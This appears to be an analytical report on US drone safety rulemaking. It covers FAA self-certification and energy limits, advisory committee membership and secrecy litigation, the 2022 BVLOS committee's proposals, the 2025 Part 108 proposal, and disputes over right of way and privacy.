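1. A manufacturer, a standards body or anyone else submits a test method, which the FAA calls a means of compliance. The FAA decides whether the method is good enough.
2. The manufacturer tests its drone by an accepted method, or shows by analysis or inspection that the drone meets the limits.
3. It sends the FAA a declaration of compliance that names the method and certifies that the drone passed.
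4. If the FAA accepts the declaration, it adds the model to a public list. The manufacturer must also supply operating instructions, and the drone must carry a label showing its category.
5. The FAA may later inspect the factory and technical data, watch tests, or withdraw its acceptance if it finds a defect. The manufacturer must have a process for reporting defects to the agency and the public.

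No industry standard existed yet, so the FAA offered a method of its own. The manufacturer measures the drone's top speed in level flight and its speed after an unpowered fall from the greatest height it can reach. It then takes the highest combination of the two that a foreseeable failure could produce and calculates the energy:

*E* = 0.0155 × *w* × *v*²

Here *E* is the energy in foot-pounds, *w* the weight in pounds and *v* the speed in feet per second. A one-pound drone that hits someone at 26 feet per second delivers 10.5 foot-pounds and passes the Category 2 test. At 40 feet per second it delivers 24.8 and passes only the Category 3 test. To pass the Category 2 test, a three-pound drone can hit at no more than 15 feet per second, or about 10 miles per hour.

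The formula assumes that all the energy reaches the person. A manufacturer whose drone crumples or carries a parachute can propose a different method that accounts for these features, but the FAA said it would review custom methods more closely and more slowly than those from standards bodies.

This is still self-certification, though with more FAA oversight than the word suggests. Its weak point is that there was not yet a scientific way to link a specific amount of energy to a specific likelihood of injury, as the FAA admitted.

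The FAA's final rule, published in January 2021, kept self-certification and the limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds. It extended the ban on exposed parts that cut skin to drones of 250 grams or less, which the proposal had exempted. It also created a Category 4, very different from the committee's, for drones with an FAA airworthiness certificate. A manufacturer that cannot meet the energy limits can therefore seek government approval instead.

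### The committee that could not agree

Objections from police and security agencies delayed the proposal on flights over people. The agencies worried that they would not be able to tell who was flying a drone over a crowd. In May 2017 the FAA convened another committee, on remote identification, a kind of electronic number plate that a drone transmits as it flies.

That autumn, Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported that most of the committee's members had not signed its final report. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, who said that hobbyists, police groups and different parts of the drone industry had disagreed on issues including which drones authorities should be able to track. The FAA released the committee's report on 19 December 2017, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Releases Report of UAS ID and Tracking Aviation Rulemaking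 Committee* (2017).

Members who declined to sign the report may still have supported parts of it, and the account does not give each company's position. Still, the split shows why a count of industry seats can mislead. Some of the largest companies wanted more regulation, at least of other people's drones. Amazon and Alphabet's X laboratory wanted every drone in areas with delivery flights to broadcast its identity and position. Their automated drones would be safer if they could detect all the others, and other people would pay for much of the equipment. For hobbyists and companies that sell cheap drones, the requirement would mostly be an added expense.

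A court ruling made agreement harder. On 19 May 2017, judges struck down the requirement that hobbyists register their drones, because a 2012 law protected hobbyists from new FAA rules. Without registration, it was unclear whether the FAA could require hobbyists' drones to identify themselves. Congress restored registration that December.

The FAA went ahead despite the lack of agreement. In its 2019 proposal on flights over people, the agency said it would settle its policy on remote identification before making those flights routine. It published final rules on both in January 2021. The remote identification rule requires most drones that owners must register to broadcast their identity, their position and the location of the operator or take-off point. Drones without the equipment may fly in certain approved areas. Manufacturers of drones with built-in equipment again declare their own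 compliance. Recreational drones of 250 grams or less are exempt, so the task force's 2015 threshold now applies here too.

### The Drone Advisory Committee's private working groups

The Drone Advisory Committee was a standing body subject to the openness rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. But it did much of its detailed work through a subcommittee and three task groups, which dealt with government regulation of drones, access to airspace and funding. These groups met in private and did not publish their agendas or minutes.

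In 2018 the privacy group EPIC asked for the records of the committee and all its groups, and sued when it got no answer. According to its complaint, 18 of the 32 members (56%) had ties to companies or organisations that designed, made, operated or managed drones. Another nine came from traditional aviation, two from universities and three from public office. EPIC also alleged that no member represented a privacy, consumer safety or other public interest group. EPIC (2020) later said the committee had consistently ignored privacy even after naming it as a top public concern.

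EPIC won part of the case. In February 2019 a federal district court ruled that the committee's own records were public, and the FAA then released 652 pages, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases* page. But the court held that the FAA could withhold records that the smaller groups had never given the full committee, and EPIC appealed.

On 30 April 2021, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the ruling by two votes to one in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Drone Advisory Committee*. Judge Katsas reasoned that the Act covers groups that advise an agency. The smaller groups advised only the full committee, and the FAA had explicitly forbidden them to send recommendations directly to the agency. Minutes showed that the committee had sent drafts back for changes, so it did not approve them automatically.

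Judge Wilkins disagreed. He wrote that the FAA had created the groups to help it make drone policy, and that one of its most senior officials called and attended their meetings. He therefore considered their advice to be "for" the agency, however it reached the agency. He warned that agencies could now have groups deliberate in complete secrecy as long as a public committee handled the advice at the end. However, he accepted that a group's records do not automatically belong to its parent committee.

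The majority's reading of the Act is reasonable, but it leaves a large gap in the public record. The withheld records include minutes of the private meetings and drafts of proposals that the groups abandoned. If someone had suggested a privacy rule or a stricter test and the companies had blocked it, the evidence would be in those records. The case does not show that this happened, but outsiders cannot find out without the records. In June 2021 EPIC (2021) asked the full court to review the decision, which it called "a legal roadmap to evade the public scrutiny" that Congress had intended.

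The FAA kept the committee going under new charters and later renamed it the Advanced Aviation Advisory Committee. The FAA's *Advanced Aviation Advisory Committee Public eBook* (2023) lists 33 members as of April 2023, under a chair from UPS. Eight came from state governments, universities, a tribal nation, a fire department, an educational foundation and the air traffic controllers' union. Nearly all the others represented companies or trade associations, and none represented a privacy or consumer group.

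One of its task groups dealt with testing more directly than the original committee's groups had. The FAA asked the group how industry could use the 2021 drone committee's recommendations to speed up the introduction of long-distance drone flights before there was a formal rule. A vice-president of Amazon's drone delivery business chaired the group, whose members included Wing, Zipline, UPS, two pilots' associations and the air traffic controllers' union. It proposed that the FAA use applications it had already approved as a standard for new ones, and replace some individual requests with ready-made exemptions. It also wanted guidance that focused on qualitative safety arguments and made numerical analysis optional. If the FAA agreed, an applicant could get permission with less evidence of its own.

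## What did the 2022 drone committee want in place of certification?

The drone committee that the FAA chartered in 2021 wanted most manufacturers to declare that their own drones met the rule. For lower-risk flights it asked for even less, relying on the pilot to inspect the drone and its instructions. Only heavy drones on riskier flights would have needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA's 2025 proposal would also replace traditional certification, but it seems to rely less on pilots, and it would make some reporting compulsory.

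### Waivers, exemptions and type certificates

The FAA's general rule for small drones, which covers aircraft under 55 pounds, requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. A company that wanted to fly farther could apply for a waiver, which lets one operator deviate from a specific requirement of that rule. The company might also need an exemption from other aviation regulations, many of which assume a pilot is on board. The FAA decided these applications case by case. In its final report to the FAA, the committee complained that agency staff often had to refer questions of risk to their superiors, which delayed decisions and made them inconsistent.

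Type certification was one of the few other routes. It covered only the aircraft's design, so the operator of a certified drone still needed a waiver, an exemption or an operating certificate.

The Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone, shows what type certification involved. It weighs up to 53 pounds and cruises at up to 70 knots (81 miles per hour). Its manufacturer, Wingcopter, expected operators to deliver packages by flying it over people, with one pilot in charge of up to 20 drones. Wingcopter applied for certification in March 2020. The FAA proposed criteria for the drone that November and took public comments. It published the final criteria, which set out the tests the drone had to pass, in the Federal Register in March 2022, two years after Wingcopter applied and within days of the committee's report.

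The main test was of durability and reliability, and it worked like this:

1. Wingcopter describes the flights it has in mind, including the places, the weather and the number of drones per pilot. The FAA uses this description to decide how much testing the drone needs.
2. Test drones fly the full range of distances, speeds, weights, temperatures and winds, including the worst combinations. Once a drone has begun testing, the company must report every flight it makes, so it cannot leave out the bad ones.
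3. The pilots may not need exceptional skill. The company may do only the maintenance in its own instructions, and must use ground equipment that just meets the minimum specification.
4. In separate tests, the company makes important parts fail, including the motors, the radio link and the satellite navigation. The drone must stay under control and inside its permitted area.

The drone had to complete the durability and reliability flights without a crash, loss of control, escape from its permitted area or emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. The Small UAV Coalition, a drone industry group, asked the FAA not to restart the count after one failure if the company could find and fix the cause. The FAA replied that the point was to accumulate flight hours successfully, and told another commenter that no percentage of failures was acceptable.

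The criteria did not fix the number of hours. The FAA explained that a drone would need fewer hours for rural farm work than for city deliveries. The number matters a lot because a short test proves little, even if nothing goes wrong. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, 300 hours without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the drone fails less often than about once in 100 hours.

This process was already much lighter than the one for airliners. The FAA tested the drone as a whole and did not require the detailed safety analysis of each system that the Air Line Pilots Association had requested. It also rejected a suggestion from the EU's aviation safety agency to require a structured process for developing critical software. The committee was therefore objecting to a simplified certification that the FAA had designed for low-risk drones, so the usual complaint about rules made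 for crewed aircraft only partly applies.

Certification let the public comment on individual models, which a manufacturer's declaration normally does not. Fifteen commenters, most of them private individuals, responded to the Wingcopter proposal. At the pilots' request, the FAA required a more detailed description of the planned flights and of any collision-avoidance equipment the company wanted approved. The pilots also wanted every drone to have such equipment, along with software that keeps it inside a set area. The FAA refused to make either compulsory because there were other ways to reduce the risks.

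The FAA kept using type certification after the committee reported. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) sets criteria for the Hummingbird, a drone from Wing, which had a seat on the committee.

### Four levels of risk

The committee accepted that type certification suits aircraft that carry passengers, cross crowded areas and fly anywhere in the national airspace. But it planned to keep drones below 400 feet and in relatively low-risk places, where it thought certification added too little safety to justify the time and effort. Drone models also have much shorter lives than crewed aircraft, so a slow approval can take up much of the time a model would be on sale. Not every member agreed, but the committee recommended that the new rule not require type certification for all drones.

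The committee's scheme sorts flights into four levels, based on whether the operator has reduced two risks before take-off. The operator can reduce the risk of a collision in the air by planning to stay within 100 feet of a structure such as a power line, and the risk to people on the ground by planning to pass over them only briefly. The drone's energy, in foot-pounds, then determines what proof of safety it needs.

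| Level | Air risk reduced in advance? | Ground risk reduced in advance? | Drones under 25,000 foot-pounds | Drones from 25,000 to 800,000 foot-pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Pilot's inspection | Pilot's inspection |
| 2A | Yes | No | Manufacturer's declaration | Declaration and airworthiness certificate |
| 2B | No | Yes | Pilot's inspection, plus collision avoidance that meets a standard | Pilot's inspection, plus collision avoidance that meets a standard |
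| 3 | No | No | Declaration, plus collision avoidance that meets a standard | Declaration and airworthiness certificate, plus collision avoidance that meets a standard |

The pilot's inspection needs the most scrutiny, because at two of the four levels it would be enough to approve even the heaviest drones. The only exception is the collision-avoidance system at Level 2B, which would need more than the pilot's inspection. The rule would list minimum capabilities. For example, the pilot must know where the drone is, and the drone must navigate accurately enough for the flight and cope with foreseeable problems such as a lost radio link, a low battery, bad weather or a common security threat. A trained pilot would inspect the system and its operating instructions to decide whether the drone had these capabilities.

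A pilot can find a cracked propeller this way, but can't tell whether the software will react correctly when the radio link fails. For that, the pilot would have to trust the manufacturer's manual, though the manufacturer would not have had to sign a declaration or show that it had used an accepted test method. This is self-certification by the operator, and it gives the public less assurance than self-certification by the company that designed the drone.

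The committee argued in its defence that few people would be exposed to the risk. The uses it had in mind for large drones included patrolling rural railways and pipelines and spraying crops from just above a field. The argument is fairly convincing for these flights, since a crash would usually damage only the drone and perhaps the operator's own property.

The committee's approach is less convincing over towns. It explained what it meant by passing over people briefly by contrasting a drone that quickly crosses a rural road with one that covers a parade. A delivery route across a suburb falls somewhere in between. If the FAA counted such a route as brief, a delivery drone like Wingcopter's would need only a pilot's inspection and an accepted collision-avoidance system. If not, its manufacturer would have to make a declaration. A successful delivery business would also fly many drones repeatedly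 across the same area, and the committee acknowledged that the FAA might later have to consider the effect of such flights.

### What the energy limits mean

The committee set its limits by energy instead of weight to encourage manufacturers to make drones that would hit less hard. Energy rises in proportion to weight but with the square of speed, so a drone that flies twice as fast carries four times as much. By the FAA's formula for drones that fly over people, a 55-pound drone at 100 miles per hour (147 feet per second) carries:

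*E* = 0.0155 × 55 × 147² ≈ 18,000 foot-pounds

That is well below the 25,000 limit. The same drone would reach the limit at about 117 miles per hour, so most small drones would stay in the lower class.

The 800,000 limit came from light-sport aircraft, a class of small crewed aircraft that in 2022 could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, carry two people and fly at up to 120 knots (203 feet per second):

*E* = 0.0155 × 1,320 × 203² ≈ 840,000 foot-pounds

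The committee rounded this to 800,000 and used it as a precedent. Manufacturers of light-sport aircraft already declared that their products complied with industry standards, and the public accepted the result even though these aircraft carried people. It therefore seemed excessive to demand more from a drone that has the same energy, carries nobody and stays near the ground.

This is a reasonable argument for letting manufacturers use declarations. It does not support relying on the pilot's inspection, because every light-sport aircraft also needed its own certificate of airworthiness. At Levels 1 and 2B, the committee would have let a drone with as much energy as a light-sport aircraft fly with neither a declaration nor a certificate. The comparison also leaves out that the pilot of a light-sport aircraft is on board, and so has a strong reason to refuse to fly an aircraft that might be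 unsafe.

The committee thought the right speed to use might be the drone's cruising speed, its unpowered descent speed, or the highest speed it can reach in a fall, depending on the design. It left the method to later FAA guidance or an industry standard. For a drone near 25,000 foot-pounds, the choice of speed could decide whether it needed an airworthiness certificate.

Neither limit has much to do with injury. The FAA's 2021 rule on flights over people set limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds on the energy that reaches a person. The committee's limits apply to all the energy the drone has, so the two sets are not directly comparable. But if only 1% of the 55-pound drone's 18,000 foot-pounds reached someone, that would still be 180 foot-pounds, about seven times the FAA's higher limit. The committee knew that its recommendations conflicted with the 2021 rule, which it criticised for favouring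 very small drones and giving too little credit to heavier ones with good safety features.

If a drone this heavy fails in flight, it will come down too hard to be safe for people below, unless it has a parachute or something similar. Without one, it has to fail very rarely or fly where there is nobody to hit. The most important evidence a test could provide is therefore how often the drone fails.

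### What a declaration would have to prove

The manufacturer's declaration would follow the model the FAA already used for drones that fly over people, and the test method would normally come from an industry standard. The FAA could audit the manufacturer later, but neither the agency nor anyone acting for it would have to approve the drone beforehand.

An accepted method would have to cover design and performance, quality control, checks on finished aircraft, maintenance, manuals and software development. It would also need a process for finding, reporting and fixing safety problems. The committee would have let manufacturers prove these things "by test, analysis, or inspection", whereas the Wingcopter criteria required flight tests without serious failures. A standard could still include such tests, but the committee's scheme did not guarantee them, because it expected industry to write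 the detailed requirements.

The committee's proposals were particularly weak on software. The working group on aircraft wanted manufacturers to document how they developed software, test it against the system's requirements and keep a record of faults. However, it said that checking autonomous systems and unpredictable algorithms was beyond the committee's scope and outside the group's own expertise. It also believed that one pilot flying many drones posed no extra risk as long as developers built and tested the software properly. The group's stated lack of expertise on one of the hardest questions about automated drones counts against the information argument for industry-led groups, which assumes that companies know which tests would reveal a failure.

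The committee did close one gap, which arises because many operators combine a drone from one company with radios, sensors or control equipment from others. Under its plan, a company that made a major change to a drone while assembling such a system would have to submit a new declaration, and makers of ground equipment essential to safety would have to submit their own.

Heavier drones at Levels 2A and 3 would need a new kind of special airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would still make a declaration, but the FAA or a private inspector it had authorised would also inspect each finished aircraft and issue a certificate for it. The government would therefore approve each aircraft but not its design. The committee also wanted to drop the production certificate, with which the FAA approves a manufacturer's system for building identical aircraft. The manufacturer would need a quality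 system that met a standard, but the FAA would not have to approve it. The committee argued that a drone factory can build thousands of aircraft in a few weeks, that traditional inspections interrupt production, and that getting each change approved can delay safety improvements.

### Outside audits and voluntary reports

The committee was more interested in independent testing than the 2016 committee on flights over people had been. It pointed to the EU, where manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves but independent organisations must assess more hazardous ones. It suggested that an accredited laboratory could check whether drones that fly over people meet the energy and injury limits, a job the 2016 committee had wanted to leave to manufacturers.

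The committee's recommendation was mild. It said the FAA "should consider allowing" outside organisations to audit compliance, and that the audits should not be "unduly burdensome". For the highest levels of risk, it thought industry would be "well served" by an accredited assessor, but manufacturers could apparently have chosen not to use one.

The committee asked the FAA to encourage operators to report safety problems through an existing system that protects people who report them from punishment. It explicitly preferred this to a mandatory system and warned against asking for too much detail or for proprietary information. There is a good case for voluntary reports, because people are more willing to admit a near miss if nobody will punish them. But a voluntary system also lets an operator keep quiet about an embarrassing pattern of failures, and regulators can require reports of serious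 events while keeping reports of the rest voluntary.

Because reporting would have been voluntary, the committee's plan for setting safety targets would also have depended on data that operators could withhold. The committee's safety subgroup found a "data gap": figures from crewed aviation were not suitable for drones, and the FAA had no established safety targets for them. The committee wanted the agency to start from general aviation, which is mostly private and light commercial flying, and adjust the acceptable level of risk as more drone data came in.

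The committee recommended that the target for acceptable risk be "no more restrictive than" the fatality rates of general aviation, counting people on the ground and people in other aircraft separately. This wording would limit how strict the FAA could be but set no minimum for how safe drones must be. Operators could use numbers, qualitative arguments or both to show that they met the target. Some members wanted the target to vary with the type of operation, but most preferred a single set of values because it would be simpler to apply.

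### What the FAA proposed in 2025

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a new Part 108 of the aviation regulations, with "performance-based regulations" for the design and operation of drones at low altitude and for the outside services that support them (FAA, 2025). The proposal is close to the committee's plan on several points, but not all.

| Subject | Committee, 2022 | FAA's proposal, 2025 | Comparison |
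|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the drone is safe | Pilot's inspection, manufacturer's declaration or airworthiness certificate, depending on the risk | "Airworthiness acceptance" in place of traditional certification | FAA followed the main idea but seems to rely less on pilots |
| Testing | Test, analysis or inspection by an accepted method | Performance-based testing requirements, with compliance shown through accepted standards | Similar; much depends on the standards |
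| Reporting | Voluntary safety reports | Requirements for reporting and record keeping | FAA stricter |
| Operators | New rating for pilots; certificates for companies with large, highly automated operations | Separate rules for permitted and certificated operations | Broadly similar |
| Outside data services | Optional, but FAA approval needed if an operator relies on one for safety | FAA certification of service providers | Broadly similar |

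Airworthiness acceptance is the most important of these. According to FLYING, companies would obtain it by using approved industry standards to show that they meet the requirements. It closely resembles the manufacturer's declaration that the committee proposed, which the FAA would also have had to accept. How much protection it gives will depend on how closely the FAA examines the evidence. Acceptance will amount to self-certification if officials mainly check that the paperwork is complete, but it will be closer to approval if they look into the test results and sometimes refuse.

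The FAA does not seem to have adopted the committee's most permissive idea, which was to let a pilot clear an 800,000 foot-pound aircraft just by inspecting it and its manual. Drones would normally need airworthiness acceptance to fly under Part 108. This removes the level at which nobody with detailed knowledge of the design had to vouch for the aircraft.

The effect on flight testing is harder to judge. FLYING lists testing among the subjects of the new requirements, so manufacturers would have to test, but a performance-based requirement leaves much of the method to the accepted standard. The same regulation could therefore leave manufacturers facing something close to the Wingcopter test, if the standard requires many hours of flight without a serious failure, or far less, if it accepts a few short flights and a written analysis.

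The FAA clearly went further than the committee on reporting. Its announcement, *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025), includes information reporting and record keeping among the proposal's "detailed requirements", so operators could no longer choose whether to tell the agency anything. Compulsory reports would also give the FAA some way to check manufacturers' claims after the drones are in service, which is valuable when it has examined less beforehand.

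For operators, the committee proposed a new rating for remote pilots and two new certificates for companies. A certificate holder would take responsibility for any part of the flight that software controlled, train its own staff and put named people in charge. One of them could be a supervisor who oversees many drones at once and can halt them all. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's guide to the FAA's proposal, lists a similar post, operations supervisor, and separates "permitted" from "certificated" operations. The FAA therefore kept the idea that a company should answer for an automated fleet, and proposed more than one kind of authorisation.

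The committee wanted outside data services, such as systems that share flight plans so that drones avoid each other, to be optional for operators. Under its plan, the FAA would have to approve any service an operator relied on for safety. The agency later proposed a separate Part 146 under which it would certify the providers, according to AUVSI.

These similarities do not prove that the committee persuaded the FAA. The agency had already asked for a performance-based rule in the committee's charter, and before the committee reported, it had accepted manufacturers' declarations for light-sport aircraft and for drones that fly over people. Companies could also make their case outside the committee. The official record of the proposal includes letters to the FAA from AUVSI and from Lisa Ellman of the Commercial Drone Alliance, who had led one of the committee's working groups. It also includes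 notes of meetings with the alliance, two tribal nations and the EU's aviation safety agency. The differences are better evidence about the committee's power. The committee, which had an industry majority, asked for voluntary reporting and for pilots to clear their own drones, and the FAA proposed stricter rules on both.

The final rule could change this, but it was still under White House review on 3 December 2026. The 2024 law requires the FAA to base the rule on its proposal, so a general return to type certification is unlikely. Smaller changes to what operators must report, or to the evidence needed for airworthiness acceptance, could still matter considerably. According to Ryan, the GAO has identified gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate and avoid each other. Until a final rule takes effect, companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's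 sight need waivers, exemptions or certificates under the old system.

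## What became of the objections from pilots and privacy groups?

The main pilots' associations and the privacy groups were both in the minority on the 2021 drone committee, so the results of their objections show what minority members can achieve. The FAA's 2025 proposal kept the right-of-way rule that the pilots' associations opposed, but limited where it would apply. The privacy groups wanted binding duties for drone operators and seem to have gained little beyond a published dissent.

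### Who refused to sign

Of the committee's 86 members, 44 concurred with its final report as written, 20 concurred with comments, 10 did not concur, 4 abstained and 8 sent no ballot, according to a legal article on JD Supra. The opening roster had 87 members, and the difference is probably due to a change in membership, not a lost ballot. A joint letter from six of the dissenters gives a total of 89, which matches neither figure.

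The ballots appended to the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022) confirm the ten refusals. All three privacy groups refused, as did AOPA and the Air Line Pilots Association. The other five refusals came from businesses or their trade associations: Helicopter Association International, the Aerospace Industries Association, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, Airbus and Praxis Aerospace Concepts. The split over flight safety was mostly between drone companies and crewed aviation, although the Latino Pilots Association concurred with the report as written.

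Among the 20 members who concurred with comments, Zipline and the Commercial Drone Alliance wanted the report to go further. But Commercial UAV News noted that some of the approving ballots contained extensive objections, and at least two of these concerned right of way. ASTM International, a standards body, wrote that it could not endorse requiring pilots without a broadcasting device to give way to drones. Iris Automation, which made collision-avoidance systems for drones, rejected the same recommendation. It may have had a commercial reason, since a stricter rule would have helped its sales.

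The ballots don't show whether a majority supported the right-of-way changes, as the chairs believed, because members voted on the report as a whole. ASTM counts as a yes vote.

### Why the committee wanted some pilots to give way

Pilots in the United States must "see and avoid" other aircraft. When two aircraft converge, the one that is easier to manoeuvre generally has to give way, so an aeroplane gives way to a balloon. Under the general rule for small drones, they must always give way to crewed aircraft.

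The committee wanted two exceptions at low altitude. Within 100 feet of a structure, a drone would have right of way over every crewed aircraft. Elsewhere, it would have right of way only over crewed aircraft that weren't broadcasting their position, either through the standard system, called ADS-B, or through a simpler beacon.

This affected testing because it determined what a drone's collision-avoidance system had to do. Under the committee's plan, a drone flying away from structures would only need to detect other aircraft's broadcasts. Its manufacturer would not have to fit radar, cameras or microphones that could find an aircraft with no transmitter, or prove that such sensors worked.

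The FAA committee's main argument was that pilots are bad at seeing other aircraft anyway. Its final report estimated that a pilot detects about 70% of the aircraft in view but can see only about a quarter of the surrounding airspace, and so detects 17.5% of aircraft overall. The committee also cited *Cleared to Land* (Wallace and colleagues, 2019), an experiment in which ten pilots flew a small aeroplane towards a runway with a drone nearby. They spotted the drone in 12 of 40 encounters (30%). When it was moving they spotted it in 9 of 18, but when it was hovering they spotted it in only 3 of 22.

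If pilots see so little, something else must be preventing collisions, and the committee thought it was mostly empty space. It found only four collisions in 40 years between an aircraft flying on instruments and one flying visually in a common class of controlled airspace below 10,000 feet. These occurred over about 988 million flight hours. Assuming that one close encounter in 145 is on a collision course and that pilots fail to avoid about 30% of those collisions, the rate of close encounters is:

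4.05 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.0069 × 0.3025) ≈ 1.94 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour

That is about two close encounters per million hours. The committee expected even fewer aircraft below 500 feet, since most aeroplanes are not allowed to fly that low over populated areas except to take off or land.

The calculation supports the claim that aircraft avoid colliding mainly because the sky is largely empty, but it also shows that looking out of the window matters. If pilots avoided about 70% of the collisions that would otherwise have happened, there would have been about 13 without their efforts instead of four. The figures also come from the wrong setting, because they describe crewed aircraft meeting each other at higher altitudes rather than meeting a large fleet of delivery drones near the ground. The committee acknowledged that its study covered only one kind of encounter and said it knew of no better study.

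The committee also argued that drones would save lives by replacing crewed flights that are already dangerous, such as crop spraying and power line patrols. It thought this long-term gain would far outweigh a small short-term risk of collisions. The argument is serious, because low-flying crews do die when they hit wires or the ground. The chairs also pointed out that drone flights under existing rules had caused no deaths and only one serious injury. But those rules generally required drones to keep out of the way of crewed aircraft, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen under the new rule, when some pilots would have to give way to drones.

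### Who flies below 500 feet?

In letters that the FAA published with the ballots, the dissenters disputed the idea that low airspace is nearly empty. AOPA listed helicopters, crop sprayers, balloons, ultralights, powered parachutes and antique aeroplanes, all of which may legally fly there. It added that aircraft take off and land at more than 14,000 private and 5,000 public airports. It also quoted a bulletin, issued two days before its letter, in which the FAA said drone pilots commonly have the misconception that crewed aircraft fly only above 500 feet, when helicopters often fly below 400.

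Helicopter Association International wrote that patrol, construction and utility work accounts for thousands of low flights a year. It complained that members kept dismissing the problem on the grounds that "there's nobody operating down there anyway".

Neither side gave figures for how many aircraft fly at these heights by time and place. The dissenters showed that aircraft regularly use the airspace, but they did not show that collisions would be common. Still, the committee needed data more than they did, because it was asking to change a basic safety rule. The helicopter association also challenged the committee by quoting the report's own warning against applying data from crewed flights to drones.

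Many low-flying aircraft also cannot broadcast. AOPA counted more than 108,000 private and light commercial aircraft with ADS-B, but said the number had barely grown since the FAA made it compulsory in some airspace in 2020. Some ultralights and older aircraft have no electrical system to power it. OneSky, a technology company that concurred with the report, made the same point about hang gliders and powered parachutes. Airbus added that the people at risk in a collision are mostly those in the crewed aircraft, which would lose priority under the new rule.

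The strongest objection, that pilots can't give way to a drone they can't see, came from the committee's own evidence. To support it, the Air Line Pilots Association attached the *Cleared to Land* study to its dissent. The pilots in the experiment knew that a drone would be there, and they flew in good visibility. Even so, those who spotted a moving drone did so at an average of 1,593 feet. At a slow approach speed of 65 knots, that leaves 14.5 seconds, only about two more than the FAA's recommended minimum for avoiding a collision. The drone was hardest to spot when it hovered. It was only about a foot wide, and a larger one would be easier to see, but many delivery drones are small.

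The committee proposed making drones more visible with lights or paint and training pilots to expect them near structures. These measures would help, but the right-of-way rule itself would not prevent collisions. If neither aircraft could detect the other, the rule would mainly determine who was to blame for a collision. The helicopter association argued that the rule would move legal liability away from drone operators.

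The pilots' groups had financial interests too. AOPA opposed making its members buy broadcasting equipment, so under its preferred solution the drone companies would pay for nearly all of the new technology. Its safety argument could still be right, and there is a case for making newcomers pay for the risks they introduce.

### What the FAA did with right of way

The FAA's 2025 proposal adopted the committee's basic idea but added exceptions. The table compares the positions on flights away from structures.

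| Subject | Committee, 2022 | Dissenting pilots' groups | FAA's proposal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft that is broadcasting | Drone gives way | Priority based on manoeuvrability; both must avoid a collision | Drone gives way |
| Crewed aircraft that is not broadcasting | Aircraft gives way to the drone | Priority based on manoeuvrability; both must avoid a collision | Aircraft gives way, except in Class B or C airspace, over the most densely populated areas, or when taking off or landing at an airport or heliport |
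| Must the drone detect aircraft that are not broadcasting? | No | Yes | Only in Class B or C airspace or over the most densely populated areas |
| Must crewed aircraft carry a broadcasting device? | No | No, according to AOPA | No, but the FAA asked for comments on the idea |

The exceptions in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busy airports, would protect many airline passengers, but the committee had designed its right-of-way rule mainly for uncontrolled airspace. The Air Line Pilots Association had wanted to keep these drones out of all controlled airspace. The FAA opened more airspace than the union wanted but attached stricter conditions to part of it. Over farmland, where drones are more likely to meet crop sprayers or ultralights, pilots of aircraft without a transmitter would still have to give way to drones.

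It is hard to tell how much of this came from the dissents, because the committee's own report already had a section on airports and heliports and proposed that drones give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. The clearest move towards the dissenters is the requirement that drones in busy or crowded places detect aircraft that don't broadcast.

Most of the public comments mentioned right of way. The online docket shows more than a million comments, but the FAA counted only about 3,100. The agency did not explain the difference in its January 2026 notice, so the lower figure is safer to use. Some commenters thought that rules that changed from place to place would confuse pilots, and many doubted that crewed aircraft could give way in practice. Others said that equipment for detecting silent aircraft was too expensive and that its value was unproven.

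When the FAA reopened comments in January 2026, it asked seven questions, all about how to make crewed aircraft electronically visible. For example, it asked which portable devices were already on sale, how soon others could reach the US market, and whether a device should warn the pilot when it stops working. None was about whether drones should have to detect every aircraft. The FAA would still consider earlier comments on that subject, but it would treat new ones as out of scope.

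In the notice, the FAA also hints at its preference. It describes a smaller group of commenters who wanted drones to bear more of the cost, and says they offered no solutions to the practical problems. The dispute could therefore end with the FAA requiring more crewed aircraft to carry a transmitter. This would address the danger of aircraft that don't transmit, but AOPA opposed it as strongly as the right-of-way rule.

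GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), published the following month, focused on low-altitude airspace at Congress's request. It says drones can already use GPS, sensors or radar to detect other aircraft. But the GAO found that the FAA had not identified any steps beyond the 2025 proposal towards two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. Broadcasting a crewed aircraft's position lets a drone locate it but doesn't show the pilot where the drone is.

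The GAO's one recommendation was that the FAA develop and begin to carry out specific actions, with technical milestones and clear roles for government and others. The Department of Transportation agreed. The recommendation supports part of the pilots' case, though it does not settle who should give way. The Air Line Pilots Association had complained in 2022 that the committee would not require drones to communicate with nearby aircraft or air traffic control. Several technology companies on the committee had also wanted more networked traffic management, which some of them hoped to sell.

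### Why privacy stayed voluntary

In December 2021 the three privacy groups sent the committee's leaders and FAA staff a joint memo. They warned that a company could use its delivery flights to film the homes along the route, or follow customers home from a shop, without anyone on the ground knowing. They asked for several binding rules:

- Commercial and government operators would publish a privacy assessment covering the purpose of their flights, the drone's sensors, the data it collects and who receives them.
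- People on the ground could use a free phone app to find out who was flying a nearby drone and why.
- Local governments could restrict flights to protect privacy, and the FAA would take complaints.
- Congress would limit the data that operators collect. A drone inspecting a railway, for example, might have to block out neighbouring gardens.

The assessment would not have burdened operators much by the standards of safety testing. They would have written it themselves, much as manufacturers declare that their own drones comply, and the FAA would not have had to approve it. But the committee preferred voluntary practices. EFF's *Letter of dissent to BVLOS UAS ARC Report of February 25 2022* (2022) objected that these give operators no real incentive to comply. It also said that the committee had discussed noise but not intrusion, and that its answer to public opposition was to educate the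 public.

The News Media Coalition, whose members include the Associated Press and The New York Times, objected from the other side. It concurred with the report except for a line describing general consensus on giving privacy legislation further consideration, which the coalition said had not existed. It argued that state laws and private lawsuits already protect people from intrusive photography, and that tracking journalists' drones could expose their reporting to the government. These concerns are reasonable, but they are a better argument for careful news-gathering exemptions than for leaving delivery companies without any duty.

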